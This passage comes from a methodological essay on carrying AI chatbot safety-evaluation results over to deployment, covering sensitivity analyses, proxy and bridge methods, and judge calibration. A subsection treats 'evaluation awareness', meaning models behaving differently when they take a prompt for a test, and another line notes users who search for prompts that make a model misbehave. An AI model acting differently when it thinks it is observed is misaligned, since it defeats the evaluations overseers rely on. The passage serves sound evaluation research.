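correlation × SD(w*) × √((1 − p) / p).

The square root is 1 for an outcome that occurs half the time, 5.7 at 3%, and about 100 at one in 10,000. With the same spread of weights, a correlation of 0.01 would therefore double a rate of one in 10,000. Such small correlations are normal for rare harms. If both groups' harm rates were a tenth as high (0.2% and 1.2%), the overall rate would still double between the test and deployment, but the correlation would be only 0.055. A ceiling on the correlation that looks strict to someone used to common outcomes can be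 very loose for rare harms.

The bound based on Λ has a related problem. Weights have to average 1, which tightens the bound when the outcome is common but has almost no effect when it is rare. With a test rate of 60% and Λ = 2, the other 40% of cases must have a weight of at least 0.5, so the deployment rate can be at most 80%, or 1.33 times the test rate. With a test rate of 3%, every harmful chat can have a weight of 2 if the other 97% have a weight of 0.97, so the deployment rate can still be twice the test rate.

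### What the analyst has to supply

Clinical researchers have developed several sensitivity analyses for carrying trial results over to new populations. They differ mainly in what the analyst must know or assume about the unmeasured cause of the shift.

The easiest case is a driver that the evaluator can measure in the test but not in deployment. Suppose test participants answered a question about distress. The test then shows harm rates of 12% and 2%, and only the share of distressed users in deployment is missing:

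deployment rate = 2% + share × 10 points.

A developer who believes the share will be between 20% and 50% should expect a rate between 4% and 7%. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, use the same approach for treatment effects. They fit a model to the trial, insert a plausible range for the driver's average in the target population, and plot the result. They recommend taking the range from data on similar populations, or, if little information is available, using a wide range so that readers can apply their own knowledge. They caution that their basic linear model may not suit yes-or-no outcomes, but a straight line fits exactly here because there is a single yes-or-no driver.

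This is a good reason to ask test participants about a suspected driver even if deployment logs won't record it. The remaining assumption is about the share of distressed users, which a product team can discuss more easily than a correlation.

Other methods do not require the analyst to name the driver. Huang describes earlier work by Dahabreh and colleagues, who had the analyst specify a bias function, which gives the error for each value of the measured variables and serves to correct the estimate. This is awkward for rare harms, since subtracting two points from a 1% rate gives an impossible result. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, offer a version that works for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies the odds of harm by a factor e^η. If p(x) is the test rate for cases with measured variables x,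 then

Q(Y = 1 | x) = e^η p(x) / (e^η p(x) + 1 − p(x)).

With η = 0, there is no unmeasured shift. Doubling the odds raises the 3% rate to 5.8%, and quadrupling them raises it to 11.0%. Among chats with the same measured variables, the factor also equals the odds that a harmful chat comes from deployment divided by the same odds for a harmless chat. One number can therefore represent any combination of hidden drivers, but Dahabreh and colleagues stress that the data contain no information about its value.

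Huang uses three parameters: the share of the variance in the ideal weights that the analyst is missing (R²), the correlation between the missing part and the treatment effect, and the variance of the treatment effect. All three have finite limits, unlike the parameters of many earlier methods. But if the measured variables explain none of the shift, as in the running example with its constant topic weights, R² is 1 and the usual formula doesn't work. The analyst then has to supply the variance of the ideal weights directly.

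*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) assumes that the treatment effect changes linearly with the hidden variable. The bias then equals the change in the effect per unit of the variable, multiplied by the difference in the variable's average between the two populations after adjustment for measured variables. For a harm rate, this is the formula that opens the running example, 10 points × 30% = 3 points. An analyst who can set an upper bound on the size of each factor can multiply the bounds to get the largest possible error.

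Because such ceilings depend on the units of the hidden variable, Asiaee and colleagues also give a version in terms of variance explained. This version also assumes that the difference between the populations is the same at every value of X. In a pool with equal numbers of test and deployment chats, distress explains 12% of the variance in whether a chat comes from test or deployment and 4.4% of the variance in harm. These figures again correspond to an error of 3 points.

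The table compares the methods on the example, starting from the 3% test rate and applying each one to a harm rate.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Value at which the rate reaches 5% | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the weights | Λ | 1.67 | 4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Share of distressed users in deployment | 30% | 40% |
| Dahabreh and colleagues | Factor for the odds of harm | 1.70 | 2.06 |
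| Huang | Correlation, if the weights have a standard deviation of 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Asiaee and colleagues | Strength × imbalance | 10 points × 20% | 10 points × 30% |

### One system's rate instead of a treatment effect

These methods mostly concern the difference between two treatments, while a release limit applies to one system's rate. This makes part of the analysis easier, because the variance of a single system's outcome follows directly from its test rate. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so the variance of the treatment effect is unknowable and Huang has to use an upper limit for it.

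However, the analyst has to consider more hidden drivers, including those that would cancel out in a difference between two treatments. The method of Dahabreh and colleagues needs the least adaptation because it estimates the average outcome under each treatment separately, so an evaluator can use just one of the two estimates. A developer comparing two chatbots can also run both on the same message, which is impossible with patients. But the developer still cannot observe what the same user would have done after each response.

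### Choosing the parameter

Each of these calculations is easy once the analyst has picked a value, but that value determines the answer. In a simulation by Asiaee and colleagues, the range of possible bias never contained the true effect when the assumed strength of the hidden variable was too low, and always did once the assumed strength reached the true one. Adding sampling error widened the intervals enough to contain the true effect at every setting, but with a large enough sample, they would again miss it when the assumed strength was too low.

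One response is to report how strong a driver would have to be to change the conclusion, and let readers judge whether that is plausible. Huang's robustness value summarizes this in one number. It is the share of the variance that the missing part of the weight would have to explain, both in the ideal weights and in the treatment effect, to produce a bias of size b:

RV = ½ (√(a² + 4a) − a), where a = b² / (σ² × Var(w)),

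σ² is the variance of the treatment effect and w is the weight used.

For the estimate of 3.5% from weighting on the distress flag, with the variance of harm as σ², a bias of 1.5 points would bring the estimate to the limit, and the robustness value is 0.19. The actual bias is 2.5 points. Distress explains only about 3% of the variance in whether a chat ends in harm, but the missing part explains 83% of the variance in the ideal weights. An analyst who reasonably doubted that any hidden factor explains 19% of the variance in harm could therefore wrongly conclude that the system is safe to release. The robustness value assumes a driver that explains equal shares of the variance in harm and in the weights, which is unlikely for a driver of rare harms. Huang recommends also plotting the bias for all combinations of these two parameters, which would reveal the problem.

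#### Benchmarking against measured variables

Huang's other tool compares the hidden variable with variables the analyst measured. The analyst leaves out one measured variable, recalculates the weights, and uses the change to estimate the bias from a hidden variable of the same strength. Dividing the size of the original estimate by this bias shows how many times stronger than the omitted variable a hidden variable would have to be to reduce the estimate to zero.

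Huang tested this on the job-training program by carrying the result from one site, Omaha, over to 15 others. After weighting, she estimated that access to the program raised earnings by $1,360. Of the measured variables she used as benchmarks, the strongest was whether a participant was Black. Omitting a variable that strong would cause a bias of about $630. To bring the estimate to zero, a hidden variable would have to be more than twice as strong as that one, 2.8 times as strong as age, or 4.4 times as strong as previous earnings. The actual effect at the other sites was $1,250, so the conclusion that the program helped was correct. However, when she carried over the result from another site of similar size, it was more sensitive to hidden variables.

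Benchmarking assumes that the hidden driver resembles the measured ones. But analysts measure what they have thought of and what is easy to record, and an unmeasured driver can be stronger than any of these. In the running example, the only useful benchmark is the flag. Including it changed the estimate by 0.5 points, so a hidden driver of equal strength would add another 0.5 points, and one three times as strong would bring the estimate to the 5% limit. Distress leaves an error about five times the benchmark, which is enough to exceed that limit. The flag is a weak benchmark for the same reason that it failed as a correction.

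Overlap among the measured variables can also make a benchmark too small. In the job-training data, leaving out years of education produced an estimated bias of only $20, perhaps because the weights still included high school graduation. Huang's method lets the analyst leave out several related variables together, which should help with overlap, but not with an unmeasured cause of the shift that is unlike any of the measured variables.

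A transported estimate can have a high benchmark ratio and still be far from the effect estimated directly in the target population. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* used data from 14 American cohorts to estimate the effect of secondhand smoke during pregnancy on birth weight in a Denver cohort. The transported estimate was a loss of 455 grams, and the benchmarks implied that a hidden variable would have to be at least 5.3 times as strong as any measured one to erase it. But the estimate made directly from the Denver data was a loss of 45 grams, about a tenth of the transported estimate. If a hidden effect modifier caused the whole gap, it produced nearly five times as much bias as the strongest benchmark, maternal education. The researchers warn that confounding and errors in the exposure data could also have contributed, so this is not a clean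 test of benchmarking.

### Checking whether several tests agree

An evaluator with more than one test suite can look for signs of an unmeasured cause of shift before guessing its strength. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* proposes carrying each study's result over to the target population separately, then testing whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If the measured variables account for all the relevant differences, the results should agree.

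The researchers simulated three trials and hid one effect modifier from the analysis. At the usual 5% significance level, the test detected a moderately strong modifier in 38% of simulations with 500 people per trial, 65% with 1,000, and 93% with 2,000. Because the test has low power in small samples, they suggest a significance level of 10% or 15%, which produces more false alarms. At 15%, the test detected the modifier in 81% of simulations with 1,000 people per trial. In the birth weight study, they applied the test to three cohorts whose transported estimates were a loss of 122 grams, a gain of 57 grams, and a loss of 1,219 grams. The p-value was 0.109, which they took as suggestive evidence of an unmeasured effect modifier.

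Rare harms require larger samples. In the earlier example, one suite has 10% distressed users and a harm rate of 3%, and the other has 20% distressed users and a harm rate of 4%. With 1,000 chats in each suite, the comparison would detect the difference only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,300 chats in each.

Agreement between suites is weak evidence that the result will carry over to deployment, because comparing suites cannot reveal a bias they all share. If a developer recruits for every suite from the same panel of volunteers, each suite will have 10% distressed users and a harm rate of 3%, which is half the deployment rate.

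### Whether measured shift predicts unmeasured shift

Knowing how large unmeasured shifts usually are would help. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for a pattern in these shifts across 680 studies at 65 sites, using data from two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result from the first site's full results and the characteristics of the second site's participants, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then compared the prediction with the second site's actual result.

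Even after adjustment for these characteristics, 95% prediction intervals contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than unadjusted intervals did, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programs in which changes in measured characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

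But the size of the measured shift did help predict the size of the unmeasured shift. To compare the two, Jin and colleagues expressed both in standard deviations. For the measured shift, they took the difference between the sites in each characteristic's average, divided it by that characteristic's standard deviation, and combined these values into a root mean square. For the unmeasured shift, they took the change in the part of the result that the characteristics did not predict, and divided it by that part's standard deviation. On this scale, the unmeasured shift was usually smaller than the measured one. Without the standardization, the pattern disappeared or became much less useful.

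Their explanation is that the sites differed in many small, random ways. If a population is divided into many small groups by all its characteristics, and each group randomly becomes a little more or less common, every characteristic tends to shift by a similar number of standard deviations, whether or not it was measured. The unexplained part of the result tends to shift less, because some of the variation in results comes from randomly assigning treatments, which works the same way at every site. Using the measured shift as a limit gave intervals that were reliable and much shorter than those based on the worst case.

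For the chatbot, this rule would replace a guess about Λ with a measurement. The flag rate rises from 26% to 44%, or 0.41 standard deviations. An unmeasured shift of the same size would change the harm rate by 7 points, so the range around the estimate of 3.5% would run from 0% to about 10.5%. That range contains the true rate but is too wide to determine whether to release the chatbot. If the evaluator had recorded only topic, which does not shift, the rule would have implied no unmeasured shift, and the estimate would have stayed at 3%.

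The rule may also not apply to a product release. The laboratories were trying to repeat the same experiment under the same conditions, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like that. As a counterexample, they describe one study that recruits university students and another that recruits only middle-aged people. A safety test with paid volunteers, followed by a release to anyone who signs up, looks more like the counterexample. Some users will also search for requests that make the model misbehave, so the shift they cause is aimed at its weaknesses instead of being random.

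## Experiments in which the true answer is known

To check a transport method, researchers need to know the deployment result independently. In a simulation, they can calculate it because they write the equations. With real records, they can hide a variable, change the mix of cases, and withhold the new outcomes until the method has made its predictions. In both designs, researchers usually create the latent shift themselves, so a good result shows that an estimator works on a limited sample of data that fit its assumptions, but gives no evidence that deployment fits them.

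Most of these experiments also measure how well a model predicts individual outcomes, not how well it estimates a deployment rate. They often use AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Adding five percentage points to every predicted risk would raise an estimated harm rate from 3% to 8% without changing the AUROC. A method can therefore have a high AUROC and still mislead a developer about whether the harm rate is below the limit for release.

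### Simulated shifts

Tsai and colleagues tested their concept-based bridge method on a simulated yes-or-no outcome. One hidden group made up 10% of the training data and between 10% and 90% of the target data. They compared the bridge method with ordinary training, covariate-shift weights, label-shift weights (which assume that only the mix of outcomes changes) and two versions of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method for recovering the hidden groups. The bridge method's accuracy and AUROC hardly changed across the range and stayed close to those of a model trained on target data. The other methods got worse as the hidden group's share approached 90%, including label-shift weighting, whose weights were calculated from the true target outcomes.

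The comparison with the recovery methods is a little uneven, because the bridge method used W and C from the target and the recovery methods used only X. Tsai and colleagues therefore gave one of the recovery methods W as well, but it did no better.

The next test used pictures of a heart rotated by an angle, which served as the hidden cause U. The proxy was a noisy cosine of the angle, and the target contained mostly angles that were rare in training. Again the bridge method's error stayed near that of a model trained on the target, while the other methods' errors grew. But the angle is visible in the picture, so U was hidden only in that no method received it as a number. Once the concept variable is fixed, the angle also changes the outcome by at most 0.05 in either direction, which is less than the random noise. The test is probably difficult more because the training and target angles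 overlap so little than because a cause is unmeasured.

With several training populations and no concept variable, the results were less even. The table shows AUROC averaged over ten runs.

| Hidden group's share in training populations | Share in target | Pooled training | Best other method | Bridge method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 90% | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
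| 40%, 50%, 60% | 90% | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70%, 80%, 90% | 40% | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The bridge method closed 59% of the gap between pooled training and training on the target in the top row, 77% in the middle row and 22% in the bottom row. Tsai and colleagues attribute the difference between the top two rows to how close the training populations are to the target. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the target is equally far from the average training population in the middle and bottom rows.

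They also ran a simulation with a continuous hidden variable, U, and only two training populations, and adaptation still worked. This is compatible with their cosine example, in which no finite number of populations is enough. In the simulation, the average outcome is (2U − 1)X and the average of the proxy W is 2U − 1, so W × X is an exact bridge. Both averages are linear in U, so the simulation contains nothing like the wave that causes the failure in the cosine example, and it doesn't show how often such waves occur.

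### Real records with an imposed shift

Tsai and colleagues ran a harder test with chest X-rays. The task was to predict from an X-ray whether the radiologist had found nothing wrong. They resampled hospital records so that 10% of women and 90% of men in the training data had no finding, then shifted these proportions step by step to 90% of women and 10% of men. They used patient age as W, hypothesizing that older patients have more findings.

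With the radiology report as the concept variable, the method recovered much of the performance of models trained on target data. However, the "no finding" labels come from the text of the report, and the concept variable is a numerical summary of that same report. The method also uses this summary in the target, so the target records nearly contained the outcome, and a developer with such records would have little need to transport results.

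The method failed when Tsai and colleagues tested it without the reports, using two training populations in which 10% and 20% of women had no finding. The adapted model barely beat one trained on the pooled data, and it did not beat kernel models that used no information from the target. The researchers suggest that the populations were too few or too similar for such small, noisy samples.

The arithmetic supports them. In the running example, the estimate for deployment was −2 times the result of one test suite plus 3 times the result of the other. Extrapolating from 10% and 20% to 90% requires multipliers of −7 and 8, which magnify sampling error about tenfold, and each training population had only 250 cases.

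Age may also have been almost useless as a proxy. One hidden group consists of women without a finding and men with one, in equal numbers, and the other of women with a finding and men without. If age depends on findings but not on sex, both groups have the same age distribution, so age (W) carries no information about which group a person is in (U).

A release decision would not have needed any adjustment here, because the imposed shift changed which patients had no finding but not how many. Half the patients in every population were women, so the overall share without a finding was always 50%.

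Prashant and colleagues first tested their method in a simulation in which the shares of three hidden groups changed from 15%, 35% and 50% to 70%, 20% and 10%. Their method predicted 89.6% of the new cases correctly, compared with 52.3% for the best competing method and 48.4% for ordinary training. The gains were much smaller on US census records.

| Prediction task | Hidden variable | Source of information about it | Ordinary training | Best other method | Prashant and colleagues |
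|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | Disability | Public insurance and independent living | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Has public health coverage | Age | Artificial proxy, right 80% of the time | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | Artificial proxy, right 95% of the time | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | Several training populations | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year ago | State | Several training populations | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

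In the top three tasks, the minority group grew from 5% of the training data to 95% of the test data, a far larger shift than the running example's 10% to 40%. The biggest improvement came from a proxy that the researchers generated themselves and set to be correct 95% of the time.

Only the employment task used real recorded proxies. There the method beat its closest competitor by 0.7 points, less than that competitor's run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points. These proxies probably violate one of the method's assumptions. Public insurance should be unrelated to employment among equally disabled people, but eligibility in the United States often depends on income. The method still did 3.9 points better than ordinary training, so a violation of this kind need not eliminate its benefit.

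The results by state depend on which states the researchers chose. They picked Puerto Rico and South Dakota because prediction accuracy there differed most from that in California. With the same states, the method beat ordinary training by 7.8 points when predicting income and by 0.3 points when predicting whether people had moved.

The table doesn't show whether this method is better than a bridge function. Tsai and colleagues' multi-population bridge method needs both a proxy and several populations, but each task supplied only one of the two, and Prashant and colleagues substituted random noise for the other. The bridge method's low scores therefore reflect its performance without the data it requires. Its computing time also grows with the cube of the sample size, while that of Prashant and colleagues' method grows linearly, which would matter to a developer with hundreds of thousands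 of conversations.

### Weaker proxies and fewer populations

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues estimate a probability directly, so their errors are closer to what a developer wants to know. They generated 25 random sets of probabilities, simulated five datasets of 20,000 cases from each, and compared their estimates with the true answers, which averaged about 50%. With two training populations, the average error was 4.0 percentage points for an estimator that fits the whole model, including the hidden variable, and 5.8 points for one that puts observed frequencies directly into the formula. Adding a third population while keeping the number of cases per population about the same reduced both errors to about 2.5 points.

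The errors grew with the condition number of the matrix of proxy frequencies, which measures how much small errors in those frequencies can be magnified. It is large when the proxy's frequencies are nearly the same in every training population. In the running example, the flag fires for 26% of chats in one suite and 32% in the other, which gives a condition number of about 20. The weak flag described earlier fires for 46% and 47%, which gives a condition number of about 100.

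An evaluator can calculate the condition number before release, and Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues suggest treating estimates with a high condition number as unreliable. This check detects only weak proxies, not a flag that works differently in deployment, because the condition number depends only on the test populations. A large sample does not always make up for a weak proxy, since some of their estimates still had large errors with 100,000 cases.

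They also found that their estimators did better than simpler ones, such as one that adjusts for the proxy as if it were U. They compared them only on simulations in which ignoring U would cause an error of more than 10 points. This is a reasonable way to study strong confounding, but the advantage would be smaller in a typical simulation.

Rahiminasab and colleagues deliberately made their proxies poor. They used two fully simulated datasets, the rotated images, records of premature infants and US census data. Even for the last two, they kept only the covariates and the division into populations, and generated U, W and Y themselves. Their method chooses a few cases to query from the target and uses them to adapt a bridge. Two of every five queried cases come with outcomes. The table gives the mean squared error at the largest shift.

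| Dataset | Ordinary training plus a few target outcomes | Bridge without target outcomes | Rahiminasab and colleagues | All target outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Rotated images | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Premature infants | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

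At the smallest shift, a competing method did better than the new method on three of the five datasets, but the new method outperformed it as the shift grew. The two columns on the left show the most important comparison for a release. On three of the five datasets, a bridge without target outcomes did worse than ordinary training with a few of them. Even a few real outcomes from a limited release may therefore be more useful to a developer than an elaborate adjustment based on a poor proxy.

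The simulations required extrapolating far beyond the training data. Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the shifts as changes in the variance of U around a roughly fixed mean, but the distributions they list raise the mean from 0.4 to 0.8. The two training populations have means of 0.33 and 0.35. Predicting the mean of U at the largest shift from those two means would require multiplying them by −27 and 28. No method could extrapolate that far with any precision from the 35 initial cases per population.

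The experiments also don't meet the conditions of the theorem that motivates the method. The theorem requires at least as many training populations as there are classes of hidden values that can be distinguished using the proxy. The experiments had only two training populations, but the discrete proxy has four such classes and the continuous one has many more. The theorem also assumes that differences within a class don't affect the outcome, and in these experiments they do. So the theorem can't explain the good results. The method's use of target outcomes is a more likely explanation. The choice of cases may also have helped, since the competing methods received outcomes for randomly selected cases.

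Rahiminasab and colleagues show that a finer proxy makes the populations easier to distinguish, but they do not plot prediction error against proxy quality. The simulations by Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues are better evidence of how proxy quality affects accuracy.

### A shift that the researchers did not create

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues also tested their method on hotel searches from the travel site Expedia. They wanted to know how likely users are to click on a hotel if it appears first in the results. Good hotels tend to rank higher and also attract more clicks, so the raw click rate mixes the effect of position with the effect of quality. For some searches, Expedia had put the hotels in random order. Clicks in those searches show the effect of position alone, so the researchers used them as the true answer.

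Each hotel was a separate population. The method learned from 25 hotels and estimated the click probability for 18 others, using only their prices as W. Nobody had resampled the data to make the hotels differ only in one hidden variable, so the latent-shift assumption could fail.

The proxy method's average error was 4.4 percentage points. Pooling the raw click rates of the 25 training hotels gave an error of 5.1 points, and adjusting for price in the ordinary way gave 5.3. The proxy method was 0.7 points better than pooling, a modest gain compared with those in the simulations. Using the target hotels' own clicks from the non-random searches gave the largest error, 8.0 points.

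The proxy method's 95% intervals overlapped with those from the random searches for all 18 hotels, but so did the intervals based on the target hotels' own raw clicks. Wide intervals overlap easily, and the proxy method's intervals had a median width of 14 points, which would be far too wide for a developer with a 5% limit. The random searches used as the benchmark are also a sample, so some of the measured error comes from them.

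It is unclear whether price was a valid proxy. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues consider it plausible that price reflects unrecorded features such as distance from the city center. Their method allows price to affect clicks directly, but requires price to be unrelated to position among hotels with the same unrecorded features. They did not know how Expedia's ranking algorithm worked, and if it used price, this requirement was not met.

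Su and colleagues compared weight-loss drugs without knowing the true answer, so their comparison cannot show whether the proxies brought the estimate closer to it.

### Tests of language models

None of these proxy papers applies a bridge function to the safety evaluation of a language model. The closest work with language models uses reweighting.

Shi and colleagues predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its scores on older ones. Anyone can get the true score by running the model on the new benchmark. The setting also favors reweighting, because whether a program passes its tests depends on the prompt and the response, not on the user's distress or intent. When the model is fixed and the complete prompt is recorded, the only remaining source of error is how the prompts are described. Accurate predictions in this setting would not carry over to harms that depend on who reads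 the answer.

The benchmark *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) fixes the weights in advance, and applying them changes the models' ranking, just as the new chatbot and version B of the old one swap ranks between the test and deployment. But known weights remove the problem of an unmeasured driver, so a benchmark like this can show that weighting matters, but not whether a developer's estimated weights are right.

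#### Could a "looks like deployment" score stand in for evaluation awareness?

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) scores how much a prompt looks like deployment to a model, rewrites prompts to raise that score, and measures how the model's behavior changes. This kind of score is a natural candidate for W when U is whether the model takes the prompt for a test. A developer could calculate it for both test and deployment prompts.

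The original and rewritten prompts form two test populations, so the rewriting could supply the second source of variation. Suppose, for illustration, that the score classes 20% of the original prompts, 50% of the rewritten prompts and 95% of deployment prompts as deployment-like, and that the misbehavior rate is 3% on the original prompts and 4% on the rewritten ones. Misbehavior then rises by one percentage point for every 30-point increase in the share classed as deployment-like. That share is 45 points higher in deployment than on the rewritten prompts, so the estimated misbehavior rate in deployment is 5.5%.

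This works only if rewriting changes nothing relevant except whether the model recognizes a test. A rewrite that makes a prompt more natural may also make the request vaguer or the stakes less obvious. If that alone reduced misbehavior by half a percentage point, the measured rate on the rewritten prompts would be 3.5% and the estimate would be 4.25%, under the 5% limit. Evaluators could check for such side effects by asking people whether the original and the rewrite make the same request, though people may not notice every difference that affects a model's behavior.

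The score must also be equally accurate in both settings. If its designers built it by contrasting test prompts with deployment prompts, it may measure formatting or topic instead of whether the model recognizes a test. Real deployment prompts would then score high even when the model suspected a test. If the model also recognizes every rewritten prompt as a test, overlap still fails, whatever the score.

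A developer could try out a bridge function on a safety evaluation before deployment. In the running example, the evaluator would ask test users about their distress, use the answers to divide the chats into one set with 10% distressed users and another with 40%, and then withhold the answers from the estimate. The evaluator should then be able to recover the second set's 6% harm rate from the first set, using the flag and the sleep question. The answers would also let the evaluator check whether poor sleep is related to harm among equally distressed users, which is impossible when distress is unmeasured. This experiment would not test how the flag behaves in deployment, because both sets consist of people who knew they were taking part in a test.

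## Paired records of offline scores and live outcomes

Evaluators of language models rarely observe harm directly and usually rely on a surrogate outcome, such as another model's rating of each response. If they base a release decision on this score, they must assume, beyond their assumptions about users, that it relates to real outcomes in deployment as it did in the setting where someone last checked. Researchers can test this assumption when they have paired records, which give both the score and the outcome for the same systems.

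Offline scores can differ widely from live outcomes, as they did in one medical trial. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people, some of whom could consult one of the models. Those with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group without one.

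The unmeasured cause of the shift here is what users tell the model and what they take from its reply. Participants often left out important symptoms or did not act on a correct suggestion. A benchmark that supplies the full case and grades the answer includes no such users, so overlap fails and reweighting its questions could not have predicted the result. Simulated patients did not predict it either. The participants were acting out scenarios, so the trial does not measure the rate for people who are really ill.

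### Calibrating a judge on trusted labels

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a way to correct a cheap judge's scores and to detect when the correction stops working. The evaluator first obtains trusted labels for a small share of one system's responses and fits a function f(S) that converts the judge's score, S, into the expected label. The function never decreases as the score rises, and it can also account for response length, because judges tend to favor long answers. To evaluate a new system, the evaluator generates responses from it, has the judge score them, and averages f(S).

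The error of this estimate is exactly

E_new[Y] − E_new[f(S)] = E_new[Y − f(S)],

the average difference between the trusted label and the calibrated score on the new system's responses. The transport condition is that this average is zero. It can fail even when the prompts are identical, for instance if the new system writes in a style that the judge overrates. It is also a fairly weak condition, since overestimates for one group of users can cancel underestimates for another.

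To test the condition, the evaluator collects another 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new system and checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. If it is, Landesberg and Narayan advise recalibrating on the new system or not reporting an absolute rate.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The calibration came from Llama 3.3 70B and carried over to a second run of the same model, to the model with a different system prompt, and to the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system deliberately set up to give poor, confusing answers. The calibrated scores overstated that system's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the audit detected this. For the other systems, 95% intervals based on the calibrated scores contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw scores never contained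 it.

The "true value" in this experiment was a rating by GPT-5, and the cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The experiment therefore shows that a small model's ratings can stand in for a larger model's. It used no data on users' experiences and could not reveal a harm that both models miss.

#### When the users change

The audit covers a change of system, while the running example involves a change of users. Suppose that a judge marks 80% of harmful chats and 10% of harmless ones as risky, in both the test and deployment. In the test, where 3% of chats end in harm, it marks 12.1% of them. Trusted labels show that 19.8% of the marked chats and 0.7% of the unmarked ones ended in harm. In deployment, where the harm rate is 6%, the judge marks 14.2% of chats, and the calibrated estimate is

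14.2% × 19.8% + 85.8% × 0.7% = 3.4%.

Weighting on the distress flag gave almost the same wrong answer, because marked and flagged chats both end in harm more often in deployment than in the test.

A different correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, works here. It has the same form as Srivastava's correction for a detector with known error rates, and it gives (14.2% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 6%. It relies on the judge's error rates staying stable, rather than on a given score keeping the same meaning. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches in a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of responses, in which the judge had to pick the preferred response. The first response won about 51% of the time. Their own method's estimate was 14 percentage points too low when they calibrated on a sample where the first response won 30% of the time, and 14 points too high when it won 70%. The average error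 of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.7 points throughout. With matching samples, however, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points against 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

Neither method helps if distress changes what people do with a reply but doesn't affect the text of the chat. The judge then marks 12.1% of chats in both settings, and both methods return 3%.

An audit with trusted labels from deployment could detect either failure, but it needs many labels when harms are rare. In the example where the calibrated estimate is 3.4%, the average difference is 2.6 points. An audit of 200 chats would detect that difference only about 40% of the time at the 5% significance level, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 530 chats. Those 530 labels alone would give the harm rate with a standard error of about one point, so using the judge would save little labeling.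 The audit also can't be run before release, because there are no deployment outcomes to label yet.

### Why weighting old responses did worse

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new systems without generating new responses. They weighted each of the old system's logged responses by how much more likely the new system was to produce it, and expected this to work once they had stabilized the weights. But the weighted estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 94% for the best version of the calibrated surrogate. Adding the weighted responses to the surrogate did not improve it.

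Effective sample size did not reveal the problem. For the three systems that really differed from the old one, it was below 1% with the raw weights and between 82% and 95% after stabilizing. As with the distress flag, it was high because the weights were nearly equal and so corrected very little. Such weights give an estimate close to the old system's average, whatever the new system is like.

Landesberg and Narayan give two reasons for the failure. One is that the weights were inaccurate to begin with. The weights depend on the probability each model assigns to a whole response, and the hosting service did not reproduce these probabilities reliably. For a second run of the same model, all the weights should have been equal, but the effective sample size was 26% instead of 100%.

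The other is poor overlap. Landesberg and Narayan define a region of responses typical of the new system, which contains 90% of what it writes. For the larger Llama model, only 19% of the old system's responses fell in that region. If a share α of the new system's responses and a share β of the old system's fall in such a region, the standard error of a weighted estimate from n responses is at least

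σ × α / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome among similar responses in the region, and χ² measures how differently the two systems distribute their responses within it. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.19, the ratio α/√β is only about 2. Landesberg and Narayan report a total inflation of about 24 for this model, so most of it presumably comes from the last term. They could not separate the effect of poor overlap from that of the inaccurate probabilities.

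These weights correct for a change in what the system writes. The result is not evidence against weights on users' characteristics, which correct for a different change and involve far fewer categories. It suggests that a developer who can run the new model should do so, and use weights to adjust for the mix of users and requests.

### Predicting changes instead of levels

A developer often wants to know whether a particular change, such as a new system prompt, will improve outcomes for users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that a judge's agreement with people does not answer this, because agreement concerns individual outputs. The decision depends on whether changes that raise the score also tend to improve the live outcome. The paper calls this trial-level surrogacy, after a term from clinical trials, where a blood test may predict which patients survive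 but not which drugs save lives.

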